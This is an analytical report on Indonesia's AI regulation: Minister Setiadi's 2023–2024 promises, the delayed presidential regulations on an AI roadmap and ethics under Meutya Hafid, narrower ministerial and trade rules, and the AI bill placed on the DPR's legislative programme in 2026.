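Setiadi also treated job losses as a skills problem. In the speech to businesses on 15 June, he said that AI could threaten 83 million jobs and create 69 million. ANTARA's *Menkominfo ajak pelaku bisnis manfaatkan AI untuk tingkatkan usaha* (2024) reports that he recommended training, online courses and cooperation between companies and universities. On 24 September, less than four weeks before he left the ministry, he told an ASEAN forum that AI could help detect cyberattacks and called for better digital literacy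 (IndoConnect Singapore, 2024).

In these reported remarks, Setiadi did not commit to a ministerial regulation, a presidential regulation or an AI law, or give a date for one. No 2024 statement by him on rules for deepfakes has been found either. The lack of such statements is only weak evidence of his views, because reporters choose what to quote and a minister may leave a subject to his deputy. He also had more urgent problems, especially after a ransomware attack on a national data centre in June led to calls for his resignation. But Nezar's plans and deadlines can't be counted as Setiadi's promises.

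### Did Setiadi change his mind?

Setiadi's statements, taken in order, can be read as a growing commitment, from soft guidance to binding law. On 13 December 2023 he called the guidance "just a starter" and said only that the level of regulation would be adjusted. Nine days later he promised a law. In April 2024 he asked Blair's institute for help because Indonesia had nothing beyond the circular.

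The other interpretation is that he planned from the start to issue guidance first and a law later. The best evidence is from 19 October 2023, two months before the circular, when Setiadi warned that AI imitations of people's voices and faces could set Indonesians against each other during the election. ANTARA's *Pemilu 2024 Menkominfo ingatkan bahaya penyalahgunaan AI* reports that he also said AI needed regulation, but only after thorough study. He argued that the government should not make rules that kept changing, and that for the moment he was sure only about the importance of ethics. He then acted in that order, issuing an ethics circular in December and promising that a law would follow.

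The October statement does not settle whether Setiadi promised binding rules, because people also used "regulation" for the circular. In December, VietnamPlus' *Indonesia to issue regulation on the utilisation of AI* reported that he would soon issue a "regulation" that might take the form of a circular letter. He could have meant something similar in October, when his quoted words did not mention a law or binding force.

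Even so, the evidence suggests that Setiadi planned to issue guidance first and binding rules later, rather than that he changed his mind. His position would have changed only if he had earlier said that guidance was enough or that Indonesia should not have binding rules, and no such statement has come to light. The closest is the August remark about not hurrying to prohibit things, but Nezar made it, and even he was talking of binding rules by November. Setiadi announced the law at the same press conference as the circular, so he never presented the circular as a permanent answer.

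Setiadi's position changed in how firmly he committed himself. In October and on 13 December, he said stricter rules would depend on further study and on how the technology developed. On 22 December he promised a law and explained when the ministry would take it to parliament. In 2024 he went back to speaking of "regulations" and "governance" without saying what form they would take or when they would come. He may have lost interest, or he may have been waiting for the new DPR, as he had said he would. Waiting would explain why he said nothing more about a law, but not why he was silent on the ministerial regulation that Nezar kept announcing, which needed Setiadi's own signature.

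## What became of the promised rules?

By early December 2026, more than two years after Setiadi left office, Indonesia still had no general binding rules on AI. Setiadi's successor, Meutya Hafid, had overseen the drafting of two presidential regulations, but there was no report that President Prabowo Subianto had signed either. The law Setiadi promised had reached only the DPR's list of planned bills. Two ministries had issued narrower rules that bind some businesses.

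### Meutya Hafid's deadlines

Meutya confirmed on 4 December 2024, six weeks after taking over, that the government had only the circular. According to VOI's *Not Yet Making Strict Regulations, Komdigi Admits Indonesia Lacks AI Supporting Infrastructure*, she wanted the public and the country's infrastructure to be ready before the government issued stricter rules, so that the rules would not hold back AI. Many areas still lacked good infrastructure, and she gave no date.

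On 13 January 2025, she promised a regulation within three months. Infrastructure can't have improved much in the six weeks since the earlier statement, so readiness was probably never a firm condition. The Jakarta Post reported that Nezar Patria, who had stayed on as a deputy minister, led the work.

The ministry missed that deadline and several later ones. It planned to release a national AI roadmap as a presidential regulation by mid-2025, then by October. Juwita (2025), in *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*, reported that officials had completed the draft in August and sent it to the State Secretariat, the president's administrative office. On 25 September, Nezar said the ministry aimed to start checking the draft against other rules, a step called "harmonisation", by the end of the month (Antara, *Indonesia's AI regulation set for harmonization in late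 September*, 2025). Four weeks later, Meutya postponed the roadmap's release to early 2026.

In February 2026, Kuniawan reported in *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* that a second presidential regulation, on AI ethics, was 90 per cent complete and awaiting the president's signature. It is unlikely to have been both, since a regulation awaiting signature should already be complete. On 11 June, Meutya said the ministry was still consulting American companies and adjusting its draft, according to Harian Jogja's *Regulasi AI Disiapkan, Pemerintah Dorong Produktivitas Digital RI* (2026).

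Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026) reported on 22 June that the roadmap draft was awaiting Prabowo's signature and it was unclear when he would sign. Later that week, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reported that the ministry had submitted both drafts to the State Secretariat. The roadmap draft had already been there in October 2025, so the ministry had probably taken it back for changes.

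American companies may have added to the delay. Wahyudi Djafar, who wrote parts of the roadmap regulation, told Reuters that companies such as Meta, IBM and Microsoft had contributed to the draft. But this could have been ordinary consultation, and the ministry had missed several deadlines before Meutya mentioned the talks in June.

Nothing suggests that Prabowo signed after June. CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026) reported on 17 July that the government was still preparing the roadmap and the ethics rules. Liputan6's *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026) reported the same on 20 October.

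### What the two drafts would require

The roadmap regulation is mainly addressed to the government. It sets out how ministries and regional governments should adopt AI from 2026 to 2029, especially in the president's priority programmes. In the free meals programme, for example, officials would use AI to design regional menus, monitor kitchen hygiene and detect irregularities. Reuters also found a plan for a "sovereign AI fund", which the state wealth fund Danantara would mostly handle. By December 2026, nearly a year of the roadmap's period had passed.

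Article 9 of the draft would create a coordination task force under the communications minister. According to Fitrianggraeni and Putri, of the law firm Anggraeni and Partners, it would monitor the roadmap and try to prevent ministries from issuing overlapping rules. Haryanto had called for a single hub for AI regulation in early 2024, and the task force would give Komdigi much of that role, though with the power to coordinate other ministries and not to overrule them. The draft would also require investors to include plans for developing local talent in every strategic investment.

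The ethics regulation would affect companies more directly. In a separate note on a 2025 version of the draft, Fitrianggraeni and Putri explain that it covers ministries, developers, data providers and end users, and sorts uses of AI into three levels of risk: unacceptable, high and low. Developers and other businesses would have to

- assess their own AI systems and report periodically to the relevant ministry, by answering questions about bias, transparency and privacy;
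- reduce risks through technical safeguards and stress tests;
- and report incidents through a standard procedure.

Kuniawan also mentions a duty to label AI-generated content. According to Reuters, government bodies would have to report AI-related risks, including deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data. The ministry may have changed some of these duties when it revised the draft in 2026.

The ethics draft goes well beyond Circular 9/2023, which has no provision for reporting to the ministry. In May 2024, Djafar wanted binding rules to cover four subjects, and the two drafts together deal with all of them.

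The promised rules would still be hard to enforce. Juwita reported in 2025 that the planned presidential regulation would carry no penalties because only laws can impose sanctions. But only *criminal* penalties need a law, so leaving out administrative sanctions would be the government's choice. Without them, a company that never submitted its self-assessment would break a binding rule, but the ministry would need another legal basis to punish it.

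Heru Sutadi, director of the Indonesian ICT Institute, told Juwita that penalties for misusing AI could come only from existing laws such as the ITE Law and the PDP Law. But in October 2025, a year after the PDP Law's adjustment period ended, the government had not yet issued the law's implementing regulations or set up its supervisory body. The experts in Kuniawan's report broadly welcomed the ethics regulation, but they worried about unclear definitions of risk, overlapping requirements and who would enforce it.

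### The narrower rules that did arrive

Meutya's ministry issued one binding rule on AI, Ministerial Regulation 15 of 2025. It took effect on 22 October 2025, a year after Setiadi left, and applies to AI-based programming businesses under KBLI 62015. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, these businesses must adopt internal policies on data and AI ethics, meet competence standards in AI and data science, and tell the public about their technological innovations, subject to privacy and legal requirements. They must also send the ministry an annual report on how they manage, secure and govern data.

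The Bandung chatbot company that had no AI ethics policy in early 2024 must have one under Regulation 15, and the annual report gives the ministry a regular chance to ask about it. But the 2021 ministerial regulation already required a policy, so the new regulation adds less than it might seem to. As Morrison Foerster describes it, Regulation 15 does not make the circular's nine values compulsory or require the company to tell users that AI writes the answers. The law firm mentions no penalty for breaking the regulation.

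The regulation also has a minor drafting problem. Indonesia's 2025 industrial classification moved AI-based programming from code 62015 to 62194, and the ministry has not amended the regulation to match. A company registered under the new code could argue that the rule does not cover it, although the activity is the same.

The Trade Ministry went further on disclosure. Its Regulation 19 of 2026, in force since 8 June 2026, requires businesses that use AI in electronic commerce to tell consumers when AI has generated, displayed, recommended or promoted a product or service. They must also ensure that AI-generated information is accurate. Platform operators must have internal controls in proportion to the risk, and a way for customers to complain about AI-generated information or have it corrected. If the Bandung chatbot recommended goods for sale, the company would now have to disclose that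 it uses AI. The rule would probably not apply if the chatbot only answered general questions.

The trade regulation is a "vertical" rule in the terms Setiadi used in April 2024, meaning that it covers a single sector. It came into force before the government had issued any new "horizontal" rule on AI. The Financial Services Authority (OJK) had published AI governance guidance for banking in April 2025, which it called a minimum benchmark for the sector.

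### The case for an AI law

Meutya argued in June 2026 that Indonesia needed its own AI regulations. She described a presidential regulation, although Antara's *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026) makes her argument sound like support for the kind of statute Setiadi had promised. She said the ministry would provide a "broad umbrella" and leave each sector to write more detailed rules. The framework would give priority to ten sectors, including health, education and finance.

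Meutya's main example does not fully support her argument that Indonesia needs a clear legal framework. In 2025 the government blocked World App, a service that had paid Indonesians for scans of their eyes, but it did so without an AI regulation. Clearer rules might have deterred the company or made clear what it could lawfully collect, but the example is at least as good an argument for enforcing existing law.

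Legal officials at the ministry were not planning a statute either. A student asked whether the ministry would amend the ITE Law to cover AI or push for a separate AI law. Nandini, the legislative drafter, replied that it was preparing the two presidential regulations and had no plan yet to amend the ITE Law for AI. She did not mention a new law.

Others thought this was too little. The Jakarta Post's September editorial, *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026), called reliance on executive orders and decrees alone "fundamentally insufficient for a technology this consequential". Heru had said a year earlier that Indonesia should ideally have a dedicated AI law. Their argument is strongest on penalties and permanence, because a law could create new offences and rights to compensation, and a later president could not repeal it alone, as he could a presidential regulation.

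The government's main worry was that rules might slow the use of AI. In December 2024 Meutya said that regulation must not hinder innovation, although she also wanted legal certainty. In June 2026 Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, the ministry's director general for the digital ecosystem, said the planned rules were an "enabler" and not a matter of compliance. According to Harian Jogja, he cited research showing that about 80 per cent of Indonesians had used AI but that its contribution to productivity was only about 13 per cent.

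Those figures do not show that a law would do harm. If four in five people already use AI, the problem Edwin described is how well they use it. Analysts who spoke to Reuters blamed Indonesia's weakness as a *developer* of AI on a lack of chips, other infrastructure and skills. A badly written law could make these problems worse by adding costs for small companies, but a lack of rules can also slow adoption. In October 2025 Meutya advised government institutions not to use AI until they had internal rules, which they were to write after the roadmap came out. If institutions followed her advice, the government's delay of the roadmap also delayed its own use of AI.

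The economic forecasts behind this concern are also uncertain. The roadmap draft repeats the US$366 billion figure that Setiadi cited in 2023, and now presents it as a 12 per cent increase in GDP by 2030. That is more than double Google's estimate of up to US$167 billion by the same year, which The Jakarta Post reported in January 2025. A 2025 report by the telecommunications company Indosat put the gain at up to US$140 billion.

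The DPR, not the ministry, eventually proposed an AI bill. On 17 November 2026 its Commission I, which deals with communications, asked for one to be added to Prolegnas. *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026) reports that Dave Laksono, the commission's deputy chair, said Indonesia still had no specific AI rules and was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore, and even further behind Europe and the United States. The American comparison is weak, since Congress has not passed a general AI law either.

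Commission I was still working on bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting, so it did not press for quick action on the AI bill. Critics of the circular had wanted the cybersecurity bill first, but it was still unfinished almost three years later. Bob Hasan, who chairs the DPR's legislation body, said the AI bill could join the short-term list if it had an academic paper and would otherwise go on the medium-term list. It was unclear from his answer whether anyone had written that paper, although Setiadi had mentioned studies in 2023.

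Faisol (2026) reports in *DPR Setuju 64 RUU Masuk Dalam Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, Siap Dibahas* that on 8 December the full DPR put the AI bill on the programme for 2025–2029, which now contains 211 bills. It is less clear whether the bill is also among the 64 priorities for 2027. The headline of Liputan6's *64 RUU Masuk Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, dari AI sampai Pemilu* (2026) includes AI, but Faisol lists no AI bill among the DPR's priorities under Commission I. Asmaaysi (2026) reports in *Prolegnas Prioritas 2027* that the legislation body had settled 62 of the priorities by 25 November. The two added later concerned human trafficking and disability. The AI bill is therefore more likely to be only on the 2025–2029 programme, which would not commit the DPR to start work on it in 2027.
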